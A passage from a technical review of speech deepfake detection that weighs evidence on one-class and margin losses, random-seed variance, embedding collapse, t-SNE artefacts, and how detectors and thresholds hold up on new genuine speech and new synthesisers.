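| Diffusion copies, several XLS-R layers combined | 10.33% |
| … and the pair loss | 8.89% |
| … and the enhanced term | 8.64% |
| … and the regularisation term | 8.25% |

The headline improvement, from 15.79% to 8.25%, comes from changes to the data, the features and the loss. The ablation suggests that roughly 3.6 points come from the diffusion copies, 1.9 from combining layers and 2.1 from the three added loss terms. Elsewhere, Cheng and colleagues attribute the 8.89% result to combining layers, but the ablation lists the same figure for a system that also uses the pair loss.

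Close copies did not always make good negatives, since those from HiFi-GAN and DAC made the average worse. Cheng and colleagues used HiFi-GAN off the shelf, and Wang and Yamagishi had found that off-the-shelf vocoders work poorly, so this result may not contradict the success of vocoded pairs. The detector also learned traits specific to the generator that made the copies. DAC copies gave the lowest EER on speech made with DAC, but raised the EER on In-the-Wild from 17.9% to 39.5%. Even the diffusion copies did not help on In-the-Wild by themselves (18.2%). The EER there improved only after changes to the features and the loss, reaching 9.2% in the final system.

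The enhanced term increased the average distance between genuine recordings and their copies from 50.6 to 75.7, but the EER fell by only a quarter of a point. Cheng and colleagues report averages over three runs but also say they fixed the random seed, so differences this small may not hold if the model is retrained with other seeds.

Two of the added terms compact spoofed speech, contrary to the asymmetry argument. The pair loss draws together all spoofed recordings and reconstructions, and the regularisation term reduces their variance further. Error rates fell with each addition. The pair loss also pushes the two classes apart, which may explain its benefit. The regularisation term only compacts, but it does so for both classes, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it on bona fide speech alone.

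## Whether the loss itself produces the gain

The last few improvements that Cheng and colleagues report are small enough that a different random seed might erase them. The same doubt applies to many results for margin and one-class losses. A lower EER may come from another change made alongside the loss, or from a favorable random seed.

### What a fair comparison needs

Isolating the effect of a loss requires keeping the network, training data and augmentation the same. Published figures for rival losses are rarely comparable in this way, because each comes from a different training set-up.

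A fair comparison also requires a comparable amount of tuning for each loss on development data. OC-Softmax has two margins and a scale factor to choose, while cross-entropy has none of these. Trying many margins gives OC-Softmax more chances to do well, and copying margins from work on a different network may handicap it.

The random seed determines the network's initial weights, the order of the recordings and the choice of any random excerpts from them. Training with several seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. Testing on more than one corpus is also necessary, because a loss may help a network exploit a quirk of one corpus, such as the length of its silences.

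A reliable comparison between detectors needs repeated runs of both. *SONAR* (2025) gives the best and mean results of three runs for its own detectors, but only a single published value for each earlier one. It reports a significant advantage over one earlier detector on In-the-Wild ($t=4.73$, $p=0.042$), and these numbers match a test that treats the earlier detector's single result as exact. If that result also varies with the seed, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

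### Margin losses over six seeds

In *A Comparative Study on Recent Neural Spoofing Countermeasures for Synthetic Speech Detection*, Wang and Yamagishi (2021) trained every combination of three kinds of spectral input, three networks and four losses on 2019 LA with six random seeds, for a total of 216 runs. The networks were variants of a light convolutional network (LCNN). One trimmed or padded every recording to a fixed length, one pooled the whole recording with attention, and one passed it through recurrent layers and averaged the result.

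The losses were ordinary two-class cross-entropy, AM-Softmax with a margin of 0.9, OC-Softmax with its original margins, and a new loss with no settings to tune:

$$L=(\cos\theta_{\text{true}}-1)^2+\cos^2\theta_{\text{other}}$$

This loss, *MSE for P2SGrad*, is lowest when an embedding coincides with its own class's weight vector and is perpendicular to the other class's. It therefore gathers known attacks as tightly as bona fide speech. The table gives the EER on the evaluation set, averaged over the six seeds.

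| Input | Network | Cross-entropy | AM-Softmax | OC-Softmax | P2SGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bank | Fixed length | 8.66% | 7.82% | 7.97% | 8.18% |
| Filter bank | Attention | 5.31% | 6.99% | 4.91% | 5.67% |
| Filter bank | Recurrent | 8.67% | 5.93% | 7.71% | 5.72% |
| Spectrogram | Fixed length | 4.50% | 5.52% | 5.10% | 3.79% |
| Spectrogram | Attention | 4.81% | 5.35% | 5.67% | 5.68% |
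| Spectrogram | Recurrent | 4.20% | 4.67% | 4.13% | 3.48% |
| LFCC | Fixed length | 2.92% | 4.85% | 3.27% | 2.71% |
| LFCC | Attention | 3.40% | 3.54% | 3.33% | 3.00% |
| LFCC | Recurrent | 3.20% | 3.22% | 3.03% | 2.44% |
| All | All | 5.07% | 5.32% | 5.01% | 4.52% |

OC-Softmax did better than cross-entropy in six of the nine combinations and AM-Softmax in only two, but OC-Softmax's overall average was only 0.06 percentage points lower than cross-entropy's. P2SGrad had the lowest average in six combinations, which does not fit the asymmetry argument well because this loss makes no distinction between the classes. The ranking also depended on the rest of the system. AM-Softmax was 2.7 points better than cross-entropy with filter-bank input and the recurrent network, but 1.9 points worse with LFCCs and the fixed-length network.

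The margins came from Zhang and colleagues, who had used them with a ResNet. Searching for margins on these networks might therefore have improved both margin losses, but Wang and Yamagishi consider the need for such a search a drawback in itself.

Individual runs varied much more than these averages. With LFCCs and the recurrent network, the six OC-Softmax runs ranged from 2.23% to 4.64% and the six cross-entropy runs from 2.67% to 3.53%. OC-Softmax did better in 24 of the 36 possible pairings of one run from each loss, but in only 8 with the fixed-length network. Two research groups that each trained one network per loss could easily reach opposite conclusions.

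To test whether two trained networks differ significantly, Wang and Yamagishi computed

$$z=\frac{2\,|e_A-e_B|}{\sqrt{\big(e_A(1-e_A)+e_B(1-e_B)\big)\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{bona fide}}}+\frac{1}{N_{\text{spoofed}}}\right)}}$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two EERs. For a single comparison at the 5% level, the difference is significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. The 216 networks form 23,220 pairs, though, and about one in twenty would pass that threshold by chance even if all the networks were equally good. Wang and Yamagishi therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold to as much as 4.7 for this many pairs.

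Two of the OC-Softmax runs above differ only in their seeds, yet the difference between their EERs, 2.23% and 2.96%, is significant ($z=5.3$). The test accounts for the limited number of test recordings but not for the randomness of training, so a significant result does not show that one loss is better than another. In the twelve runs with LFCCs and the recurrent network, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.65 points. With that much variation, an experimenter would need about 26 runs per loss for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

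Wang and Yamagishi also averaged the scores of different networks, which helps most when the networks make different mistakes. Combining three recurrent networks with different inputs lowered the EER to 1.07%. Combining four with different losses gave 2.83%, no better than a good single network, which suggests that these networks made largely the same errors despite their different losses. A17 was the hardest attack for every loss.

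The error rates are now of historical interest. They come from one corpus, so they don't show how the losses compare on other recordings.

### Displacement, spread and their ratio

Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, examined a broader claim, that adding a term to the loss can make embeddings less sensitive to changes in a recording and so improve detection elsewhere. They compared plain cross-entropy with seven alternatives:

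- Three **consistency** terms pull the embeddings of two altered copies of a recording together. They measure the difference by mean squared error (MSE), mean absolute error (MAE) or cosine.
- One **contrastive** term (NT-Xent) also pushes different recordings apart, without using class labels.
- Two **adversarial** terms (GRL and DANN) train the network to prevent a second network from telling clean recordings from altered ones.
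- **Label smoothing** adds no term but replaces the certain class labels with slightly uncertain ones.

The researchers trained AASIST3, a detector with an XLSR-53 front-end, in all eight configurations with three seeds each. They also fine-tuned four existing detectors once per configuration, in versions that trained the whole detector, only small added matrices (LoRA), or only the final layers. Including one repeated run, there were 113 runs in total. All training used ASVspoof 5, and testing used the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, ASVspoof 2021 DF, In-the-Wild, VoiceWukong and the Russian corpus RuASD.

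For the 24 AASIST3 runs, they measured the embeddings of 600 evaluation recordings, half of them bona fide, and of one altered copy of each. If $z_i$ is the embedding of a recording and $\tilde z_i$ that of its altered copy, then

$$A=\operatorname{mean}_i\lVert z_i-\tilde z_i\rVert,\qquad S=\operatorname{mean}_{i\ne j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert,\qquad R=\frac{A}{S}$$

The displacement $A$ is how far an alteration moves an embedding, and the spread $S$ is the typical distance between different recordings.

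Shrinking all the embeddings lowers the displacement, so a low displacement does not by itself show that a network ignores alterations. Suppose a network places two recordings at (4, 0) and (−4, 0) and their altered copies at (4, 2) and (−4, 2). The displacement is 2, the spread is 8 and the ratio is 0.25. Halving every embedding reduces the displacement to 1 and the spread to 4, so the ratio is still 0.25. If the weights of the final classifier also double, every score stays the same and the network is as sensitive as before. Center loss can be lowered in the same way when a linear classifier follows the embedding.

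The apparent success of cosine consistency comes from shrinking the whole embedding space. Its average displacement was 1.72, 39% lower than the 2.81 for cross-entropy, but its average spread was also 42% lower, at 2.94 instead of 5.10. The ratio of displacement to spread was therefore slightly worse, at 0.58 against 0.55. With both losses, altering a recording moved its embedding, on average, more than half the typical distance between two unrelated recordings.

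Lysikova and colleagues compared runs with the same seed and found that no alternative loss had a consistently lower ratio than cross-entropy. The ratio's standard deviation across seeds was 0.06 to 0.19, so they could not have detected a smaller benefit with three seeds.

Shrinkage is less of a concern with OC-Softmax, because a network cannot meet margins on an angle by shortening its embeddings. The angles may still fall outside the margins on new recordings.

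### Collapsed networks and misleading plots

Four of the 24 AASIST3 runs collapsed, meaning that the network gave nearly the same embedding for every recording. The embeddings' spread was 0.01 to 0.17 in those runs and 1.85 to 13.82 in the other twenty. A working network could also have a small spread if its embeddings were short, so Lysikova and colleagues also checked measures that do not depend on scale, including the *silhouette*. If $a$ is a recording's average distance to others of its own class and $b$ its average distance to the other class, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The table gives the average over all recordings.

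| Run | Displacement | Spread | Ratio | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average | 2.81 | 5.10 | 0.55 | 0.163 |
| Cosine consistency, average | 1.72 | 2.94 | 0.58 | 0.117 |
| MAE consistency, seed 1 | 3.63 | 9.06 | 0.40 | 0.065 |
| MAE consistency, seed 2 (collapsed) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.006 |
| MAE consistency, seed 3 (collapsed) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| Label smoothing, seed 3 (collapsed) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.011 |
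| DANN, seed 3 (collapsed) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.008 |

The collapsed networks are the most stable in the study when stability is measured by displacement. Their ratios look normal because the displacement and the spread shrank together. Their average EERs of 48% to 53% show poor performance but not its cause, and one network that had not collapsed did worse, at 57.5%.

When a network trains only on bona fide speech, collapse is the easiest way to satisfy the loss. These networks trained on labelled examples of both classes, so collapse had no such benefit, but some still collapsed. Collapse also occurred with label smoothing, which adds no loss term on the embedding. Three of the four collapses occurred with the same seed, so the cause may have been an unlucky start rather than the choice of loss.

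Lysikova and colleagues plotted three collapsed runs beside successful runs of the same configurations. In a PCA projection with a shared scale, each collapsed run appears as a single point. In t-SNE plots, the collapsed and successful runs form similar-looking clusters.

The calculation behind t-SNE explains why. For each recording $i$, it turns the distances to all the others into neighbour probabilities:

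$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

It then arranges points on the page so that they have similar neighbours. It chooses each width $\sigma_i$ so that every recording has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. If all the distances shrink a hundredfold, the widths shrink with them and the plot does not change.

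Adding a constant to every squared distance does not change the plot either, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that strongly and very weakly separated data can produce identical plots. Suppose each recording is at a distance of 1 from the others in its class and 2 from those in the other class, which gives a silhouette of 0.5. If 100 is added to every squared distance, the distances become 10.05 and 10.20 and the silhouette falls to about 0.01, but t-SNE draws the same plot.

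The proof means that a cluster's tightness in a t-SNE plot does not measure its tightness in the embedding space. It does not imply that any particular anti-spoofing plot is wrong, because it allows the data almost as many dimensions as there are points, far more than a speech embedding has. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often draws distant outliers inside a cluster. A genuine recording that a one-class detector would reject for being far from the centre could therefore appear among the other genuine recordings.

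### Compact in training, scattered in evaluation

In all twenty networks that trained successfully, a single direction accounted for 63% to 97% of the variance between evaluation recordings. That direction nearly coincided with the line between the two class averages. Cross-entropy produces this arrangement by itself, and none of the added terms changed it.

On 600 training recordings, both classes were compact, with silhouette scores of 0.57 to 0.94 and within-class variance at most 0.57 times the between-class variance. On the evaluation recordings, within-class variance was 3.8 to 16.5 times the between-class variance, and no silhouette score exceeded 0.22.

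This matters to the case for compactness because a loss can shape only the embeddings of its training recordings. In this study, cross-entropy already made the training classes compact without a margin, but the compactness did not carry over to new recordings from the same benchmark. However, the figures combine the two classes, and the study does not report the compactness of bona fide speech separately. Under the asymmetry argument, new attacks are expected to scatter and only bona fide speech needs to stay together.

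### Seeds and objectives

The MSE runs serve as a control because they were almost repeats of the cross-entropy runs. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, and MSE divides this by the number of components, here 160. At the weights Lysikova and colleagues chose, the MSE term was therefore the same as the cosine term but 160 times weaker.

With seed 1, MSE had an average EER of 30.7% over the five corpora, compared with 34.9% for cross-entropy. A study with only that run might have reported a 12% relative improvement. With seed 2, MSE had an average EER of 57.5%, the worst of all 24 runs. The three cross-entropy runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, but the variation among the MSE runs suggests that this agreement was luck.

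The typical standard deviation between seeds was 6.4 to 11.7 points, depending on the corpus, while the averages of the eight configurations had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 5.6 points. Seed variation alone would give three-run averages a standard deviation of roughly 3.7 to 6.8 points, so the differences between configurations are about what chance would produce. No alternative beat cross-entropy on all three seeds, and cosine consistency and both adversarial terms did worse than cross-entropy on every seed.

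No loss was consistently best on the existing detectors either. When Lysikova and colleagues fine-tuned each whole detector, cross-entropy had the lowest average EER on two of the four, and label smoothing had the lowest on the other two, tying with MSE on one of them. Three adversarial runs on one of these detectors collapsed.

These results come from detectors that performed poorly. AASIST3 with cross-entropy had an EER of 28.8% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set and 31.4% on In-the-Wild. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* reports an EER of 7.68% on ASVspoof 5 for a detector trained only on that benchmark's data, without augmentation. Lysikova and colleagues trained for at most four epochs and did not tune the weights of the added terms. Longer training might reduce the variation between seeds, and larger weights might make the terms effective. The study also did not test OC-Softmax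 or SAMO.

### Weighing the evidence for one-class losses

Lysikova and colleagues tested weak additions to cross-entropy, most of which ignore the class labels, whereas OC-Softmax replaces the main loss and treats the classes differently. Their results therefore don't contradict the comparisons that favour one-class losses. But the random seed affected their results enough to make small gains from single runs hard to believe, including those reported for one-class losses.

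*A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) says that several comparative studies support OC-Softmax on unknown attacks. The matched comparisons in the SAMO, Adaptive Centroid Shift and QAMO papers also mostly favour it over cross-entropy, but *SAMO* used only one corpus, and the other two papers give only one result per configuration. The eight comparisons by Truong and colleagues come from only two pairs of trained networks, each tested on four sets. A lucky training run would raise all four of that network's results, so the eight comparisons are much weaker evidence than eight independent tests.

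Some of the supporting evidence also depends on a measure other than the EER. *Generalized Source Tracing* (2024) reports F1 scores for recognising genuine speech, which combine the share of genuine recordings a detector accepts with the share of accepted recordings that are genuine. With a self-supervised front-end and AASIST, OC-Softmax with an acceptance threshold of 0.98 scored 13.94% higher than cross-entropy. But it scored 6.63% higher than the same loss with a threshold of 0, so nearly half of the advantage came from the choice of threshold, which does not affect the EER.

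The evidence makes it plausible that OC-Softmax helps modestly on average, particularly with a self-supervised front-end. The six-seed comparison gives no reason to expect a large benefit, and none of these experiments combines a modern front-end with several seeds and several corpora.

### Front-end, augmentation and loss compared

*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* varied the front-end, the augmentation and the loss in three separate experiments, all with the same simple classifier. The experiments share ten test sets: In-the-Wild, the 2015 and 2019 LA evaluation sets, six parts of the 2021 data, and the audio of FakeAVCeleb, a collection of fake videos. The table gives the average EER over these sets for the best and worst option in each experiment.

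| What varied | Options | Best average | Worst average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end | Three sizes or versions of wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, Whisper | 3.60% | 11.34% | 7.74 points |
| Augmentation and extra data | None, white noise, RawBoost, each of the last two also with vocoded speech | 2.46% | 3.72% | 1.26 points |
| Loss | Cross-entropy with OC-Softmax, cross-entropy with hinged center loss, focal loss with hinged center loss | 6.37% | 6.81% | 0.44 points |

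The front-end mattered most. Even excluding Whisper, which did worst, the average EER ranged from 3.60% to 7.26% across the front-ends. For models trained and tested on ASVspoof 5, augmentation with a combination of noise, room echo and RawBoost lowered the EER from 7.68% to 3.57%.

The published averages for the losses include two further test sets and show a wider gap, from 9.15% with OC-Softmax to 7.57% with focal and hinged center loss. About three quarters of that gap comes from one set, a mixture of genuine audiobook speech and deepfakes in many languages, where the EER was 30.68% with OC-Softmax and about 16% with the other two combinations. The hinge stops the center loss from pulling embeddings that are already close enough to their centres. Without the hinge, adding center loss to cross-entropy brought no improvement.

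The three experiments did not start from the same baseline, and the paper mentions no repeated seeds. The losses appear only in combinations, so the table does not allow a direct comparison of OC-Softmax with plain cross-entropy. In the loss experiment, the front-end received extra pre-training on speech, and the detector with focal and hinged center loss averaged 6.38%. The unaugmented detector in the augmentation experiment used the same losses and averaged 3.72%. If the extra pre-training caused that difference, it did about six times as much harm as the worst choice of loss.

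In older systems too, another component affected the error more than the loss did. In Wang and Yamagishi's 216 runs, the EER averaged over the other choices ranged from 6.96% to 3.24% depending on the spectral input, from 5.32% to 4.52% depending on the loss, and from 5.44% to 4.70% depending on the network. Wang and Hansen lowered their EER from 1.67% to 1.41% by adding an attention module to the network, about twice the gain they then got from their margin loss.

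The size of each effect depends on which options the experimenters included, and including a very poor front-end makes the choice of front-end look more important. Changing the loss also adds no computation when the detector is in use, whereas the best front-end in the 2025 study had about three times as many parameters as the standard XLS-R and ran much more slowly.

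## Which changes in speech and synthesis the separation survives

Training shapes only the embeddings of the recordings it uses, but a deployed detector soon has to classify others. The synthesis methods, the kind of genuine speech, and the conditions for which the decision threshold was chosen can all change. If the embeddings of bona fide speech form a compact region, each of these changes should affect the separation differently.

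- **New synthesis methods** should cause few errors, because nearly every direction in the embedding space lies outside the region. The prediction fails if the network finds nothing unusual in the new speech and places it near the centre.
- **New kinds of genuine recording** should cause more errors, because speech from an unfamiliar room or telephone line may fall outside a region fitted to other recordings. A tighter region makes this more likely.
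- **A threshold carried to new conditions** may fail even if the detector still ranks the recordings correctly, depending on where in the gap between the classes it lies.

Suppose a detector trained with the original OC-Softmax margins places genuine speech within 26 degrees of the centre and spoofed speech beyond 78. An unfamiliar microphone moves a genuine embedding from 20 to 50 degrees, which lowers its cosine from 0.94 to 0.64. The recording still ranks above the spoofed ones, whose cosines are 0.2 or less, so the EER does not change. The recording also passes a threshold of 0.55, halfway between the margins, but fails one of 0.9, chosen because nearly all the genuine training speech passes it.

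### Genuine speech from new sources

Arora and colleagues, who found that a very tight bona fide region hurts performance on degraded speech, also measured how much an OC-Softmax detector depends on the transmission channel. They trained the detector with and without simulated landline, mobile, satellite and internet codecs. The table gives EERs for whole recordings and for one-second excerpts.

| Training data | Input | 2019 LA with simulated codecs | 2021 LA, real telephone systems |
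|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Whole recording | 4.34% | 38.47% |
| With 16 codec settings | Whole recording | 0.88% | 37.56% |
| Original | One second | 26.65% | 33.36% |
| With 16 codec settings | One second | 20.32% | 22.74% |

With whole recordings, training on simulated codecs almost solved the problem for simulated codecs but barely helped on real telephone speech. The 2021 LA attacks come from the same synthesis systems as those in the 2019 evaluation set, so the jump from 0.88% to 37.56% must come from the recordings or the telephone systems, not from new synthesis. Later detectors with an XLS-R front-end have EERs of a few percent on 2021 LA, so a better front-end removes most of this failure.

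Codecs alter both classes, so these figures do not show which class moved. *Beyond Silence* (Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2024) altered one class at a time. It tested AASIST networks trained on unaltered 2019 LA recordings, after processing either the spoofed or the bona fide recordings in the evaluation set.

| Processing | EER, spoofed speech altered | EER, bona fide speech altered |
|---|---|---|
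| None | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| MP3 compression | 0.77% | 9.07% |
| White noise | 0.39% | 31.08% |
| Loudness normalisation | 1.18% | 5.33% |

Adding noise to spoofed speech made it slightly easier to detect, while adding noise to genuine speech made the detectors confuse it with spoofed speech. The detectors apparently treat degradation as a sign of synthesis. They were trained with two-class losses, so a one-class loss did not cause this weakness but would have to overcome it.

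*Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, by Kwok, Yip and colleagues, extends the comparison to natural differences between recordings. They paired nine collections of genuine speech with the output of 164 synthesisers and computed a separate EER for every pair, because a pooled EER would mostly reflect the largest collections. The table covers two of their three detectors. The first is XLS-R with a Conformer, trained on 2019 LA. The second was trained with a supervised contrastive loss and additional resynthesised speech.

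| Genuine speech | Conformer, average EER | Contrastive, average EER | Contrastive, worst synthesiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences read aloud (VCTK) | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5% | 3% | 43% |
| Audiobooks, noisy or accented | 8% | 10% | 69% |
| Acted emotional speech | 7% | 4% | 57% |
| Meetings, headset microphone | 11% | 7% | 73% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 11% | 14% | 90% |
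| Social media (In-the-Wild) | 12% | 8% | 65% |
| Celebrity interviews (FakeAVCeleb) | 20% | 12% | 75% |
| Celebrity interviews (AV-Deepfake-1M) | 22% | 12% | 72% |

Every row uses the same synthesisers, so the differences between rows come from the genuine speech. VCTK, the easiest collection, is also the source of the genuine speech in 2019 LA, which both detectors were trained on. An EER above 50% means the detector ranks most of that synthesiser's output as more genuine than the real recordings.

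The contrastive detector had much lower worst-case errors than the Conformer, whose worst EER was above 80% on every collection except VCTK. But on average it did no better than the Conformer with distant microphones, and its gains may come from its extra training data rather than its loss. Kwok and colleagues did not test a one-class loss.

### A model of genuine speech alone

One response to changing attacks is to ignore known attacks altogether. *When Normality Shifts*, a study by Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues, applies this approach strictly. No spoofed recording influences the model or its threshold. The front-end is a frozen WavLM with about 95 million parameters, and the procedure is as follows:

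1. Cut or pad each recording to four seconds, take the outputs of WavLM's layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, and average each over time. This gives four vectors of 768 components.
2. For each layer, standardise the components and estimate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the 2,580 bona fide training utterances in 2019 LA.
3. Measure how far the standardised vector $z$ of a new recording lies from that mean by its Mahalanobis distance:

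$$d=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

4. Rescale each layer's distance by its median and spread on genuine training speech, then average the four.

In this distance, a deviation of 1 contributes 2 in a direction where genuine speech has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.25 where the standard deviation is 4. The covariance has 295,296 distinct entries, far more than 2,580 recordings can determine, so the researchers used shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix.

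Reducing the vectors to their 128 directions of greatest variation raised the EER on 2019 LA from 8.45% to 12.40%. The reduction may discard directions in which genuine speech hardly varies but synthesis leaves traces. Other detectors fitted to the same features also did worse, with an EER of 15.52% for a one-class SVM and 16.52% for plain distance to a centre.

For comparison, Niekurzak and colleagues used a supervised detector trained on both genuine and synthetic speech. It had the same frozen front-end plus a trainable HM-Conformer with OC-Softmax. In the table, a false alarm is a genuine recording that the detector rejects.

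| Measure | 2019 LA, bona-fide-only | 2019 LA, OC-Softmax | 2021 DF, bona-fide-only | 2021 DF, OC-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EER | 8.45% | 7.86% | 22.12% | 14.94% |
| Spoofs detected at 5% false alarms | 88.68% | 88.98% | 15.20% | 58.63% |
| Spoofs detected at 1% false alarms | 69.17% | 79.42% | 1.46% | 15.98% |

On 2019 LA, the model trained without spoofed recordings performed nearly as well as the supervised detector. On 2021 DF, its EER rose by 13.67 percentage points, compared with 7.08 for the supervised detector. Leaving known attacks out of training therefore did not make it more robust. Its score measures any departure from the genuine speech in 2019 LA, including those caused by a new speaker, microphone or codec. Training on spoofed examples can teach a network which departures indicate synthetic speech.

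The comparison does not isolate the effect of spoofed examples, because the supervised detector also had a trainable back-end and augmented training data. Both detectors also perform much worse than fine-tuned XLS-R systems, several of which have EERs near 2% on 2021 DF. The study shows how well frozen WavLM features work without labelled attacks, and a network trained to make the features of genuine speech compact might do better.

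### Moving and resetting the threshold

Niekurzak and colleagues set their threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of genuine development recordings, so about 1% of genuine speech should exceed it. On the 2019 evaluation set, this threshold gave 0.61% false alarms and detected 60.07% of spoofed recordings. On 2021 DF, it gave 20.23% false alarms and detected 74.81%.

A threshold at the edge of the genuine scores is sensitive to small shifts in those scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, raising their average by 1.5 standard deviations would increase false alarms from 1% to 20%. A more compact class has a smaller standard deviation, so the same absolute shift would cause more false alarms.

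Compression does not seem to be the main cause of the high false-alarm rate. The rate ranged from 18.50% for high-quality OGG files to 25.31% for files converted from MP3 to M4A, so even the best codec group was far above the intended 1%. The 2021 set also includes different source recordings, but Niekurzak and colleagues could not separate their effect from the others.

Using spoofed development speech to choose the threshold did not help, because the resulting EER threshold raised false alarms on 2021 DF to 49.86%.

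The researchers then tried to reset the threshold from unlabelled recordings, as an operator might do after deployment. The simplest rule takes the 99th percentile of all incoming scores, which assumes that nearly all the recordings are genuine. A more robust rule uses the median $m$ and the median absolute deviation (MAD), neither of which changes much when a few extreme scores are added. If $z^*$ is the distance from the median to the threshold on genuine development speech, in units of $1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}$, the new threshold is

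$$\tau=m_{\text{stream}}+z^*\cdot1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_{\text{stream}}$$

On streams of recordings from the 2019 evaluation set, the robust rule worked while spoofed speech was rare:

| Share of spoofed speech in the stream | Detection, 99th percentile | Detection, robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 62.3% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 57.1% |
| 25% | 3.6% | 34.9% |

On 2021 DF, resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to about 1%, but detection fell to about 1.5%. Even a threshold set from labelled genuine 2021 speech gave the same result. The most unusual 1% of genuine recordings score higher than more than 98% of the spoofed ones, so no threshold with a 1% false alarm rate can detect more than 2% of the spoofs. Rejecting 1% of all recordings at random would detect 1% of them.

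The failure that Zhou and Wang found on In-the-Wild is easier to repair. Their XLS-R detector rejected most genuine speech at its old threshold, but its EER of 11.2% means a better threshold would have reduced both error rates to about that level. On a sample of 2021 DF, the old threshold rejected 33.9% of genuine speech, while the EER was 7.92%. But finding a better threshold is difficult without labels. Standardising the In-the-Wild scores by their overall mean and standard deviation increased the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 89.9%, because those statistics come from a mixture of both classes.

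### A more favourable bona-fide-only result

Coletta, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Localization for Speech Deepfakes via Feature Pyramid Matching*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They first trained a ResNet, the teacher, to recognise 921 speakers. They then trained a second ResNet, the student, to reproduce the activations of the teacher's last three convolutional layers, using only genuine speech. The student should therefore match the teacher less accurately on synthetic speech. The score is the average difference between the two networks' activations.

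An optional step, discrepancy scaling, standardises the differences at each layer using a small calibration set of genuine speech. The table lists EERs for the method, for RawNet2, a supervised network that takes the raw waveform as input, and for an earlier one-class method retrained without spoofed speech. Apart from the teacher's earlier training on audiobooks, all training used 2019 LA.

| Detector | 2019 LA | In-the-Wild | Fake-or-Real | Purdue |
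|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, supervised | 10.6% | 40.9% | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| Earlier one-class method | 14.8% | 28.9% | 5.5% | 35.9% |
| Student and teacher | 21.2% | 11.3% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Student and teacher, scaled | 15.6% | 5.7% | 9.1% | 30.6% |

RawNet2 did best on the benchmark it was trained on and worst on the other three sets. But it is a weak baseline for supervised detection. BreathNet, a supervised system with an XLS-R front-end trained on the same benchmark, reached 4.70% on In-the-Wild. The WavLM model also had a lower EER on 2019 LA than either version of the student and teacher, but the results in its study look less favorable because the model was compared with a stronger supervised detector.

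Another important difference is the calibration set, whose statistics Coletta and colleagues describe as those of the test distribution. The detector thus adapts to new genuine speech before scoring it. Scaling each layer separately changes how much it contributes to the total, which can change the ranking of the recordings, whereas resetting a single threshold cannot. The improvement from 11.3% to 5.7% on In-the-Wild therefore supports the conclusion of Niekurzak and colleagues that a detector facing new conditions should update its model of genuine speech, not just its threshold. The study reports no error rates at a fixed threshold, so it does not show whether a threshold would carry over to new conditions.

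### New synthesis methods

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a margin loss on new attacks. They trained XLS-R and AASIST with AAM-Softmax on Mandarin speech, using three current voice-cloning systems for the spoofed class. The EER was 0.83% for new speakers cloned with the same systems and 24.84% for eight other text-to-speech systems, several of which use diffusion models.

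The test had 157 genuine and 169 synthetic recordings, so sampling error is about seven percentage points either way. That is too small to explain the failure, but the genuine recordings may be part of the cause, since Hong and colleagues do not state where they came from. The same detector had an EER of only 4.59% on 2021 DF, which is in English and contains more than a hundred synthesis methods absent from its training data, so an unfamiliar synthesiser is not necessarily hard to detect. Hong and colleagues trained this detector only with AAM-Softmax, so the test cannot show whether another loss would have done better.

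Newer synthesisers seem harder to detect. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, regrouped the results of Kwok and colleagues by the release year of the spoofed data. The contrastive detector's errors were low for 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. The increase was largest when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews or social media, so changes in speech and synthesis worsen each other's effects. Some of the 2024 data comes from LlamaPartialSpoof, which includes partly synthetic recordings, so better synthesis may not explain the whole increase.

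Telling the effects of the two changes apart requires a test that varies each one alone. In *SynSFX*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on sound effects like footsteps and rain, not on speech. They fine-tuned two detectors on recordings from five real collections and seven generators, then tested them with a new real collection, a new commercial generator, or both.

| Test recordings | AASIST (EER) | EAT-AASIST (EER) |
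|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources and generators | 3.23% | 2.36% |
| New real source, familiar generators | 4.28% | 2.16% |
| Familiar real sources, new generator | 30.21% | 25.63% |
| New real source and new generator | 26.17% | 30.13% |

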